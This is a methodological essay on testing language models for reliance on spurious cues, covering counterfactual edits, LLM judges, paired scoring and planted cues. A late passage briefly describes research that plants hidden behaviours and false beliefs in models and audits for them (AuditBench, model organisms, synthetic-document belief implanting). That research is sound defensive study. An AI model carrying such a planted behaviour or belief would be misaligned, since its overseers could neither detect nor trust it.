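Jaimes describes a pipeline for label-flipping edits in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, using SNLI. It begins by finding pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis that give away the label, ranked by local mutual information with a dampened count. For a word pair w and a label l, the score is

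log count(w, l) × log [P(l | w) / P(l)].

"Nobody is" ranked first for contradiction. It occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always with that label. When the ranking used the raw count instead of its logarithm, "in the" came first, although only 42% of the examples containing it are contradictions.

The pipeline then samples examples containing the top word pairs and prompts gpt-5-mini to edit the premise as little as possible so that a different label becomes correct. The hypothesis, which contains the cue, stays fixed. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a premise about a boy in a large pool but follows from a premise about an empty pool.

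Two models, gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, judge how much each new premise was edited, whether its label is correct and whether it sounds natural. Both must approve it. They are instructed to assume that anything the premise leaves out is absent from the scene. This assumption has some basis because SNLI's premises are photo captions, but it also turns many hypotheses that most readers would call neutral into contradictions.

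Every hypothesis now appears twice, with a different label each time. Half the examples with "nobody is" are still contradictions and the other half are entailments, so P falls from 1.00 to 0.50.

The procedure also changes the balance of the labels. Jaimes turns entailments into contradictions and contradictions into entailments, to make the contrast as sharp as possible, and divides the neutral examples evenly between those two labels. No edit produces a neutral example. Starting with 100 examples of each label gives these totals:

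| Label | Originals | Edited versions | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 100 | 150 | 250 | 41.7% |
| Contradiction | 100 | 150 | 250 | 41.7% |
| Neutral | 100 | 0 | 100 | 16.7% |

This procedure shrinks neutral examples from a third of the data to a sixth, and some cues still predict the label. "Tall human" appeared only in neutral examples in the original training data. After the edits, half of its examples would still be neutral, three times the neutral share of the whole set. "Nobody is" never occurs in neutral examples. A cue can therefore still be informative when its probability of occurring with a label is 0.50, so a builder should compare that probability with the label's overall share. Dividing each label's edits evenly between the other two labels would have kept the three classes equal.

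Jaimes tested the classifier ELECTRA-Small on 468 originals and their edited versions. Its accuracy was 89.4% on ordinary SNLI items and 81.6% on this set, and it got both halves right in 63.5% of the pairs. A version trained on hypotheses alone scored 49.3% and never got both halves right, because the two halves of a pair share a hypothesis and it gave the same answer to both.

Most of the drop from 81.6% to 63.5% comes from the way the scores count errors, so it adds little evidence of reliance. The classifier made about 172 errors, and about 171 pairs failed, so nearly every failed pair contained exactly one error. This pattern would appear if the classifier repeated its answer after a flip, if ordinary mistakes rarely fell on both halves of a pair, or if some edits had the wrong label.

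Further training on 14,631 originals and their edited versions raised the share of pairs with both answers correct to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary items fell to 84.1%, but only to 88.4% when each pass through the data also included an equal number of freshly sampled SNLI examples. The same pipeline produced the training and test pairs, so some of the gain may come from the model learning that the neutral label is rare in these pairs or adapting to gpt-5-mini's phrasing.

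### What each kind of edit tests

Label-preserving edits test whether a model relies on the spurious cue, while label-flipping edits test whether it responds to the features that determine the correct answer. Label-flipping edits are not enough on their own, because a model that changes its answer whenever the wording changes may do well on them.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, combined the two tests on questions that a model had already answered correctly. In "What is 50 times 20?", hiding "50" makes the question unanswerable, while hiding "is" does not. They took the share of answers that changed after edits to the meaning and, because those edits also alter the wording, subtracted the share that changed after harmless edits. If these shares are 80% and 15%, the result is 0.65. A model scores 0 if it never changes its answer or changes it equally often after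 both kinds of edit.

The result was positive for most of the 12 models and five tasks. Han and colleagues also trained Llama-3 on online comments in which words for social groups were increasingly correlated with toxicity. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy stayed high on test comments that fitted the pattern, but the model's measured sensitivity to edits fell. This measure counts any changed answer as sensitivity, even a wrong one, so edits whose correct new answers are known make a stricter test.

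Such edits are hard to write, and some methods use a classifier to decide whether they worked. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compared ways of editing a text until a classifier changes its prediction. Methods that rewrote SNLI premises in a single attempt succeeded 17–45% of the time. Giving the rewriting model feedback over several rounds raised this to 44–66%.

These rates measure the classifier's response, which is useful for explaining its decisions but not for selecting examples to test its reliance on spurious cues. If an edited premise describes an empty pool and the classifier still answers "contradiction" because of the words "nobody is", the pair exposes that reliance, but a filter based on the classifier's response would discard it. Whoever checks a label-flipping edit therefore has to judge the correct answer independently of the model under test.

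### How far to trust the checks

Code is usually safer than a language model for checking edits, where code can do the check. Ravuru and Srivastava asked models whether simple features were present in a text and compared their answers with a program's. Qwen3-32B agreed with the program 94% of the time, but only 85% when the question combined two conditions or involved a negation. Klein used a word list to confirm that negation had been added or removed, because the models used as judges had missed real changes in a pilot.

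A language model or a person usually has to check whether an edit preserved the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava tested Qwen3-32B as a judge on 1,350 inference examples on which people often disagree. It accepted 73% of the correct labels and rejected 84% of the wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 edits are faulty, a judge with those rates accepts about 582 good edits and 32 faulty ones, so about 5% of the accepted set is faulty. If 400 of the edits are faulty, that share rises to about 13%, so the quality of the final set depends on the writer as well as the judge.

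A second judge helps only as far as it makes different mistakes. A model that misreads a premise while editing it may misread it again while judging, so Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o write the edits and Qwen3-32B check them. Jaimes's pipeline uses gpt-5-mini both to write and to judge edits, so the other judge, gemini-2.5-flash, is the only independent check. Adding judges is cheap. In Ravuru and Srivastava's run on inference, writing the edits cost $6.89 and checking them cost $0.23.

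Klein's judges saw the two texts in random order, without knowing which was edited or what was supposed to have changed. Both judges accepted 93% of the edits that changed a person's gender in a biography and 58% of those that added or removed negation. Both accepted at most 29% of the edits that swapped religious or sexual identities in online comments. Agreement between the judges was only poor to moderate. When two language models reread the accepted negation edits, they rated 12% to 22% of them as broken or as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact.

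A builder can test the judge by mixing in edits that are known to change the meaning and counting how many it marks as unchanged in meaning. Tran's judge made this error in 15% of such cases. Tran also measured how much of each text had changed, since a judge can look accurate by approving edits that barely alter anything. Even so, one published example turns "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked the meaning as the same.

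Another control measures the effect of editing text without changing its meaning. Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms and measured the change in scores from classifiers that predict sentiment from a language model's internal state. Negation edits typically moved the scores by 7% to 9% of the distance between positive and negative reviews, while synonym edits moved them by 3%. A third or more of the negation edits' effect might therefore have come simply from changing the text.

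A human audit of a random sample gives the most direct estimate of the fault rate, but the estimate is uncertain when the sample is small. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), a language model added details to scenarios so that a different action became the right one. Two annotators reviewed 88 of the 351 items and judged 83 valid (94.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87.3% to 97.5%). In Ravuru and Srivastava's audit, 94 of 100 edits kept their label, and the same calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 12% for the fault rate.

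Longer texts are harder to edit and to check. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used a model to edit whole papers, and each edit took two to three minutes. Annotators judged 88% of the edits to a paper's chain of reasoning to be correct. They often disagreed about edits to conclusions, for instance about whether inserting the word "significant" made a statistical claim.

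### What faulty edits do to a measured effect

Suppose a builder tests a model on 1,000 label-preserving pairs and it gets 50 fewer answers right after the edit, a drop of 5 percentage points. Suppose also that 6% of the edits are broken, so the answer key is wrong for the edited text in 60 pairs.

Suppose a model answered 54 of those 60 items correctly before the edit. If it follows the new meaning each time, it gives 54 correct answers that count as errors under the key. That is more than the measured loss of 50, so the model may not rely on the cue at all.

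In general, let m be the measured effect, b the share of broken edits, f the average loss on the broken pairs and t the true effect on the sound ones. Then

m = (1 − b)t + bf, so t = (m − bf) / (1 − b).

With m at 5 points and b at 6%, the true effect depends on what happened in the broken pairs:

| Loss on the broken pairs | True effect on the sound pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.3 points |
| 5 points | 5.0 points |
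| 50 points | 2.1 points |
| 83 points | 0 points |

A larger test does not help, because 100,000 pairs from the same pipeline would contain 6,000 broken ones. The audit's estimate of the fault rate is also uncertain. If the true rate is 3%, more than 2 points of the effect remain even if the model fails on every broken pair. If it is 12%, a loss of about 42 points on the broken pairs explains the whole effect.

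Label-flipping edits have the opposite problem. When one fails, the original answer is still correct but the answer key lists a new one, so a model that answers both examples correctly is marked wrong on the pair. If 6% of the edits fail this way, a perfect model is scored as getting only 94% of the pairs fully right, so a 5-point shortfall is not evidence that a model relies on a spurious correlation.

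When the measured effect is small, it helps to read the pairs in which the model's result changed. In the label-preserving example, the net loss of 50 might consist of 80 answers that went from right to wrong and 30 that went the other way. A person can check those 110 pairs in an afternoon, preferably without seeing the model's answers, and the builder can then correct the key and recalculate. A random sample of the other 890 pairs needs checking too, because if an edit accidentally changes the meaning and the model repeats its old answer, the faulty key still marks that answer as right.

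## Scoring a model on matched pairs

A matched pair gives a result for each item before the edit and another after it. Comparing average accuracy before and after doesn't show which answers changed, so a model can rely on a cue without its average visibly changing.

### Robustness, win and lose rates

In SURE, their test of retrieved documents, Yang and colleagues score each pair separately. Let y be the model's answer to the original input and y′ its answer to the edited one, and let Y equal 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each pair,

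C = Y(y) − Y(y′).

C is 1 when a right answer turns wrong, −1 when a wrong answer turns right, and 0 when correctness stays the same. For N pairs, this gives three rates:

- lose rate = (number of pairs with C = 1) / N
- win rate = (number of pairs with C = −1) / N
- robustness rate = (number of pairs with C = 0) / N

The three rates add up to 1. The change in accuracy equals the win rate minus the lose rate, so large win and lose rates can cancel out. The table shows this for Mistral-7B, using questions it could answer from memory and documents that contained the answer. All figures are percentages.

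| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Lose rate | Win rate | Robustness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex style | 73.02 | 73.50 | 6.05 | 6.53 | 87.42 |
| HTML | 70.81 | 65.18 | 9.30 | 3.67 | 87.03 |
| Date before the knowledge cutoff | 65.04 | 64.90 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 94.90 |

The complex style raised average accuracy by half a point, but it changed whether the answer was correct in about one pair in eight, almost as often as HTML did. HTML lowers accuracy because its losses far outnumber its gains, as they did for Llama-3.1-8B. A builder should therefore report the win and lose rates along with the robustness rate.

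A model that fails at everything can also have a high robustness rate. When Mistral-7B didn't know the answer and the document didn't contain it, the robustness rate was about 99%. Some agreement also arises by chance. If a model got 73% of answers right before an edit and 73% after it, and its errors were independent, correctness would still match in about 61% of pairs. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) therefore compares models with a random baseline, and finds them well above it on every benchmark where it makes the comparison.

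Dividing the lose rate by the accuracy before the edit gives the share of right answers that became wrong after the edit. That share is 8.3% for complex style and 13.1% for HTML. These rates don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which can also be a sign of reliance.

### Larger, reasoning and newer models

Being able to answer from memory made Mistral-7B more accurate but hardly more robust. On questions it couldn't answer from memory, its accuracy on the unedited passages in the style test was 56.3% instead of 73.0%, while its robustness rate for complex style was 85.9% instead of 87.4%.

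Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Robustness generally rose with size up to 32 billion, but at 72 billion it fell clearly for style, source and sentence order. Size made little difference for metadata.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored below its base model, DeepSeek-V3, in all five families of edits. Its robustness rate was 84.5% for style edits, compared with 96.5% for DeepSeek-V3, and 83.3% for sentence-order edits, compared with 95.6%. Prompting Qwen2.5-72B to write notes on the documents before answering lowered its rate in four families and raised it in one. These comparisons used pairs selected because two smaller models had failed on them, so the rates do not apply to ordinary documents.

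Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two later ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The edits included typos, extra punctuation around the prompt, added context and paraphrases. For each group of edits, the researchers recorded the accuracy lost under the most damaging edit. This loss averaged 5.1 points across the groups for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The loss again did not shrink steadily with model size. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters lost 4.6, 6.6 and 3.6 points.

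Reasoning helped slightly in this test. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.38 points to typos, missing words and extra spaces when it wrote out its reasoning, and 2.79 points when it didn't. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't settle whether reasoning makes models more robust. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test once and reported the loss from the most harmful edit in each group, which tends to exaggerate the loss when results vary by chance. Stronger models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

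### Cues that point to an answer

A file format doesn't favour any particular answer, but a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" does. A tester can therefore check whether the model moved to B, as well as whether it became wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, use two measures for such cues in multiple-choice questions:

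- Harmful-cue following covers questions that the model answers correctly without a cue. It is the share on which the model switches to a wrong option that the cue names.
- Helpful-cue following covers questions that the model answers wrongly without a cue. It is the share on which the model switches to the correct option when the cue names it.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without a hint. Hints naming a wrong option change 240 of those 600 answers, so harmful-cue following is 40%. Hints naming the correct option fix 220 of the other 400 answers, so helpful-cue following is 55%. After training, both measures are 5%. A test with only wrong hints would show a large improvement, but it would not show that the model now rarely follows correct hints either.

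A model should ignore a file format whether it is a helpful or harmful cue, but it should not ignore corrections from a user who is usually right. Consistency training, which trains a model to respond the same way with and without a cue, lowered both harmful-cue and helpful-cue following in the study. Gupta and colleagues call a change selective if harmful-cue following falls by at least 5 points and helpful-cue following falls by no more than half as much.

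Testing correct hints also helps to show whether a model is following the hint or is just confused by the extra text. Following the hint lowers accuracy when the hint is wrong and raises it when the hint is correct, while confusion lowers accuracy in both cases.

The two measures cover different questions, and a model may be easier to sway on questions it gets wrong. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared both kinds of hint on the same questions, all of which the model had answered wrongly. The hint named either the correct option or another wrong one.

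### A paired test and a confidence interval

The published rates and totals for Mistral-7B convert into approximate counts:

| | Complex style | HTML |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 5,201 | 6,789 |
| Right, then wrong | 470 | 1,026 |
| Wrong, then right | 507 | 405 |
| Wrong both times | 1,588 | 2,817 |
| All pairs | 7,766 | 11,037 |

Only the pairs that changed can affect average accuracy. If an edit has no effect on the average, a change should be as likely to go one way as the other. The sign test measures how far the counts depart from an even split. Let b be the number of answers that turned wrong and c the number that turned right. For large counts,

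z = (c − b) / √(b + c),

and a value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

For HTML, z = (405 − 1,026) / √1,431 = −16.4, which is far too large a difference to be chance if the pairs are independent. For complex style, z = (507 − 470) / √977 = 1.2 (p ≈ 0.24). This tests only the net change in accuracy, and 977 outcomes changed, so the result is not evidence that the model ignores style.

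The standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

For HTML, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 6.3 points for the loss. For complex style, the interval runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.3 points.

These intervals are too narrow because many pairs share a question. The 11,037 HTML pairs come from at most 500 questions, or about 22 documents per question. If every question had the same number of documents, and all the documents for a question behaved identically, the standard error would be √22, or about 4.7, times larger. The interval for the loss would then be 2.5 to 8.7 points, which still excludes zero. An uneven spread of documents across questions would widen the interval further.

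A builder who has the individual results can get a better interval with the bootstrap, which involves resampling whole questions at random, with replacement, and recalculating the change each time. The interval is the middle 95% of a few thousand of these recalculated changes. Gupta and colleagues used the bootstrap for their test scores.

### Items chosen because a model failed

Yang and colleagues made a smaller benchmark, SIG_Wiki, by drawing 100 pairs for each kind of edit from those where both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had switched between right and wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's robustness rate on SIG_Wiki is 10.0% for style edits and 24.0% for format edits. On another benchmark, made from web pages without this selection, its rates are 87.5% and 90.8%. The low rates result from the selection, and they make the gains from later training on SURE's data look larger. Llama-3.1-8B's 94.0%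 rate for metadata edits on SIG_Wiki is hard to reconcile with the selection rule.

Selecting pairs by a model's results can make the model appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose random variation alone changes the outcome in 10% of 1,000 pairs, and a builder keeps those 100. The robustness rate on them is 0% by construction. If each pair has the same 10% chance of changing again, a new run of the same model will score about 90%.

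Selecting the pairs a model fails also raises the proportion of faulty edits. If 60 of 1,000 edits are faulty, and the outcome changes for 50 of those and for 47 of the 940 sound edits, then more than half of the 97 selected pairs are faulty. Phang, Chen and colleagues found a related problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). When they removed test items that were easy for a chosen model, the remaining items were more likely to have labels that human annotators disagreed about.

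The selection also distorted comparisons between models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model. Rankings depended on which model was used as the filter, and models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that such filtering can remove all the items that test certain skills, because the filtering model already answers them correctly.

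The main result should be the model's score on a random sample of all the valid pairs. A builder who also wants a set of hard pairs has to run the untrained model on them again to get a fair baseline.

### A preference for one letter

A model that answers D to every question is right only when the answer is D. A harmful hint on those questions names A, B or C, which the model never chooses, so its harmful-cue following is 0% and it looks perfectly resistant. Gupta and colleagues found a milder case, in which a trained Gemma model chose D on 54% of the questions that had no hint.

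As a check, they adjusted the original model's letter probabilities until it chose each letter about as often as the trained model did. For kinds of cue that were not in the training data, harmful-cue following was 0.60 for the original model, 0.49 for the adjusted one and 0.30 for the trained one. The preference for D could therefore account for over a third of the apparent gain.

They also tried a stricter count, which treated any wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose correct answer was the letter the model chose most often. With this count, the measured reduction for hints placed just after the answer options fell from 54% to 18%. A builder can detect a letter preference early by tabulating the letters a model chooses without a cue, and can reduce it by rotating the order of the options.

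### Reading the answer incorrectly

To save time, testers often take the most probable letter at the first token (piece of text) of the model's output instead of generating the answer. Llama often begins with a bracket, as in "(B)", and its vocabulary includes single tokens that combine the bracket with the letter. A scoring program that ignored these tokens gave a different letter from the generated answer on 6.9% of prompts for the original model and 19.7% for one of the trained versions. This mismatch made one training method appear to increase how often the model followed new kinds of cue.

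Gupta and colleagues then required at least 97% agreement between the two readings and used generated answers for the main test rates. The check has to cover each trained model, since training can change how a model writes its answers.

Generated answers can also cause scoring errors. When a prompt contained worked examples, the models often answered each example before the real question, and the scoring program recorded the first answer. On the benchmark made from web pages, the robustness rates changed by up to about 4 points when a language model judged the responses instead of SURE's text search for the answer. Small differences may therefore depend on the scoring method.

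### Random variation between runs

An answer may change because of the edit or because the model would have answered differently on a second run anyway. If a model has a 50% chance of getting an item right with or without the cue, its correctness will differ between the two versions half the time. This variation adds about equally to the win and lose rates, so it lowers the robustness rate without shifting average accuracy. The results for complex style show a similar pattern.

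Rerunning the unedited inputs shows how much results vary without any edits. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 tasks ten times on each of three models, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at 0. The tasks required the model to call software functions with the right inputs. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed outcome at least once. When the prompts also varied in harmless ways, Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%, but the set of tasks it passed changed.

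The published spreads can be converted into shares of changed outcomes. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, about 1% of outcomes differed between two identical runs and 3% to 4% between two versions of the prompt. For Llama-3.3-70B, about 1% differed between identical runs and 0.3% to 1.7% between prompt versions, so some rewordings changed no more outcomes than a rerun did.

Yang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, so some outcomes could change between identical runs. Adding an early date to pages changed 5.1% of Mistral-7B's outcomes. That figure includes any that would have changed anyway, so it is a rough upper limit for random variation. Complex style changed 12.6%, so chance probably doesn't explain most of its effect. The two tests used different passages, though, so rerunning the original passages would give a firmer answer.

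Averaging several runs of each version reduces this variation, but not the uncertainty from having a limited set of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the benefit for comparisons between two models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that would typically be significant was 11 points when the analysis ignored the pairing, 8 when it used the pairing, and 2 to 4 when it also averaged repeated answers.

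## Planting a known cue to see whether models learn it

Matched pairs don't show whether a model that does well has a fault the test missed, or where the fault came from in a model that does badly. Researchers can study both questions by planting a cue themselves. They build training data in which a chosen feature predicts the answer at a set strength, train a model on it, and test the model where the feature is absent or points to the wrong answer.

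*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) filtered a training set of restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning ambiance had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on it. In the test set, reviews that mentioned ambiance had lower scores, so a model that had learned the link would lose accuracy. A copy trained without the link served as the control, which matters because a reversed test may be harder for other reasons. Telling the model during training to rely on the cue recovered most of the lost accuracy at test time. Naming a different feature in that instruction, such as shoe size, was much less effective.

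In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the strength of a cue with a single number, ρ. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise a program drew it at random. If an attribute has k possible values, the surname predicts it correctly for a share ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of people, or 91% when ρ is 0.9 and there are ten cities. They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on these profiles. As ρ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about people in the training data and less often answered "I don't know" about people who were not in it. The larger models declined in the same way.

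### Three training methods

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares supervised fine-tuning with two preference-based methods, DPO and KTO. DPO uses pairs of better and worse responses, and KTO uses single responses marked good or bad. The researchers applied each method to Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using nine planted patterns at two strengths, which produced 162 trained models.

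In some datasets, the pattern was an irrelevant feature, such as a date, that appeared in the good responses but not the bad ones. In others, it was a narrow range of examples, such as only sums with answers from 1 to 5, or only document questions with the approved reply "no answer". The table gives the three models' average accuracy, in percent, when the pattern affected 10% and 90% of the training data.

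| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: keyword in the answer | 46.6 → 46.9 | 31.1 → 30.6 | 30.5 → 30.7 |
| Documents: date in the answer | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Documents: answer late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Mathematics: keyword in the solution | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
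| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 38.4 → 39.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 |

On the other two instruction patterns, accuracy was between 0% and 13% throughout, which left little room for a fall.

The paper concludes that preference methods hold up better in mathematics and that supervised fine-tuning holds up better in document questions. This is right about accuracy, but the results don't establish it for robustness. In mathematics, the preference methods already led by more than 20 points when only 10% of the data had the pattern, and there was no run at 0% to show whether the pattern contributed to that lead. On documents, supervised fine-tuning started ahead but had the two largest falls, of 12 and 36 points, while DPO lost at most 2.5 points on any pattern.

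That comparison is also confounded by differences in training settings. Supervised fine-tuning used three passes through the data and a learning rate almost seven times DPO's, while DPO and KTO used one pass. The DPO-trained models may have been less affected by the patterns partly because DPO changed them less.

A model can also learn a cue without any change in its accuracy. A model that adds an irrelevant date to every answer may still get every answer right. The tests never reversed a pattern, so the rows in the table where accuracy stayed flat do not establish that the models ignored the pattern. Counting the dates in their answers would have been a more direct measure.

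### Sentence structure tied to a subject

The study that produced the answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" planted a more abstract cue. The researchers sorted pairs of linked names, such as Paris and France, by subject area and gave each area its own sentence structures, defined as sequences of parts of speech. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the resulting sentences, then tested each pair in structures from its own area and from other areas.

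They also varied the wording. Synonyms, opposites and nonsense words kept the structure, while a paraphrase kept the meaning but changed the structure. The base models' results follow, with accuracy in the pair's own area first and in other areas second.

| Wording | Example | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | "Common knowledge suggests that Paris typically pairs with France" | 0.91 / 0.35 | 0.92 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.37 |
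| Synonyms | "Popular belief holds that Paris frequently associates with France" | 0.92 / 0.35 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.42 |
| Opposites | "Common ignorance suggests that Paris rarely connects to France" | 0.91 / 0.38 | 0.91 / 0.45 | 0.92 / 0.43 |
| Nonsense | "Common Jell-O orbits that Paris vertically collapses beyond France" | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, different structure | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.55 |

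The study's headline figure is a mean of 0.51 ± 0.06, but the wording is unclear about whether this is the drop in accuracy or the accuracy that remains. It matches the drop in the table, where accuracy over the first three rows falls by 0.51 on average, to about 0.41.

The first number in each pair is the stronger evidence. Reversing the meaning barely lowered the models' accuracy, but the smallest model lost almost half its accuracy when the structure changed and the meaning stayed the same. The 13B model did much better on paraphrases. The nonsense row shows that the effect is limited, because structure alone rarely produced the right answer.

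The researchers adapted this to test released models, using FlanV2, a training collection that builds its prompts from fixed templates. They sorted the templates for each item by whether the model answered correctly, then reworded both groups and compared accuracy. A model that relies on structure should do well on reworded versions of the first group, even those with broken meaning, and much worse on the second. On a sentiment task reworded with synonyms, accuracy differed between the groups by 0.37 for OLMo-2-7B (0.85 against 0.48), 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.33 for GPT-4o. On an inference task, Llama-4-Maverick scored about the same on both groups, which the researchers interpret as memorisation.

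This sorting has the same weakness as any selection based on a model's own results. If a template is confusing for some unrelated reason, it goes into the second group, and its synonyms are probably confusing too. The gap therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the template. To attribute the gap to a link learned in training, one must know what the model trained on, which the researchers could confirm only for OLMo-2-7B.

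### Ranking features by strength

In the experiments described so far, the planted cue competes with the right answer. A researcher working largely through AI coding tools instead made two features predict the label equally well, to see which one a classifier would learn. In one case, all the training passages were either Spanish code, labelled X, or English prose, labelled Y. The classifier could learn to recognise code or to recognise Spanish. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it labelled the passages by language.

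The researcher repeated this with 37 features, including formal tone, capital letters, sycophancy and lying. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. The researcher trained Qwen3-1.7B on each of the 663 usable pairs in both directions (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests.

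The margin of each contest is the classifier's average preference for one feature over the other on the two held-out combinations. The unit is the nat, a step on the scale of natural log-odds, where 2.2 nats corresponds to a probability of 90%. Suppose the classifier favours language over code by 8 nats on Spanish prose and 6 nats on English code. The margin D is then 7. The ranking assigns every feature a strength s so that, as nearly as possible,

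D(A, B) = s(A) − s(B).

If language beats code by 7 nats and code beats a third feature by 3, language should beat the third by about 10, much as differences in chess ratings add up.

To check the ranking, the researcher left out one pair at a time and predicted its result from the others. The predicted winner was correct in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. The order was similar in four other models, and features planted in preference data for a reward model also followed it.

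Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn a difference in style that happens to accompany the lies. Making the weaker feature more extreme, for instance by making every sentence a blatant lie, moved fine-tuned classifiers by only 3.7 nats on average. Adding a third combination of the two features to the training data, labelled by the weaker one, was more effective. It made the classifier follow the weaker feature on the fourth combination in 69% of pairs, but mostly failed when the features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7 nats.

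The ranking has exceptions. A classifier trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave almost every passage the same label. The researcher did not review the code in detail and thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall account was correct at around 80%.

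### Planted cues as a check on a test

A planted cue can also show whether a test for spurious correlations works, because the builder knows which cue is in the data. The test should flag a model that has learned the cue and pass a control model that has not. Without the control, a test that flags every model would appear to work.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted known cues to test methods that highlight the words behind a classifier's decision. They enlarged real datasets by 20% with examples in which made-up marker words determined the label. In one version, the label depended on the order of two markers. Before testing any highlighting method, they confirmed that the classifiers had learned the rule. On test sets where the label followed the markers, the classifiers scored at least 99.7%, while controls trained on the original data scored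 50%.

On the ordinary test sets, the classifiers with the planted rule lost at most 0.6 points on average, so those tests would not have revealed a cue that decided nearly every answer when it was present. Some popular highlighting methods did poorly at finding the markers, while a method that others had judged too simple worked very well on BERT.

Without such confirmation, a good test can appear to fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The 95% confidence interval also had to show a rate more than 20 percentage points above that of the control, Qwen3-14B. Only seven models passed, so even a perfect test run on all 13 might have appeared to miss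 six.

How a behaviour is trained into a model also affects how easily it can be found. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to plant harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. The researchers adjusted the training so that the versions showed each habit about equally often, but tools that inspect a model's internals still found the habit much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when it had been worked into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a natural cue would arise. A matched-pair test that included the right trigger should be less affected, because it measures the behaviour itself.

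A test can also detect traces of the planting. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models by training them on synthetic documents. Asking a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" effectively exposed these facts because of quirks in the documents. The same question would do little to reveal a cue that nobody had planted.

### How natural cues differ

Many natural cues are much weaker than planted ones. The dish in the pizza and sushi example agrees with the label in 90% of reviews, which gives an odds ratio of 81. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the contradiction label in MultiNLI. In balanced data like the reviews, a cue with that odds ratio would agree with the label in only about 63% of cases. A model that learns a cue at 90% may not learn it at 63%, so planting the cue at several strengths can help find the strength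 at which the model starts to rely on it.

Natural cues also overlap: Ravuru and Srivastava found that a single edit removed several at once. The feature-strength contests set two features against each other, and the resulting ranking did not carry over straightforwardly to cases where six features varied together.

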